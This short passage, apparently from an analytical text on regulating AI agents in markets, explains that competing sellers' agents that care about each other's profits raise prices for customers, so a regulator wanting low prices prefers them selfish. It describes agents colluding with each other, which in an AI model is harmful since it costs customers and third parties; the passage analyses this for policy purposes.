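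The regulator also has to consider people outside the pair, such as the customers who pay more when competing sellers' agents care about each other's profits. A regulator that wants low prices would prefer those agents to be selfish towards each other, even if both sellers would prefer prosocial ones.
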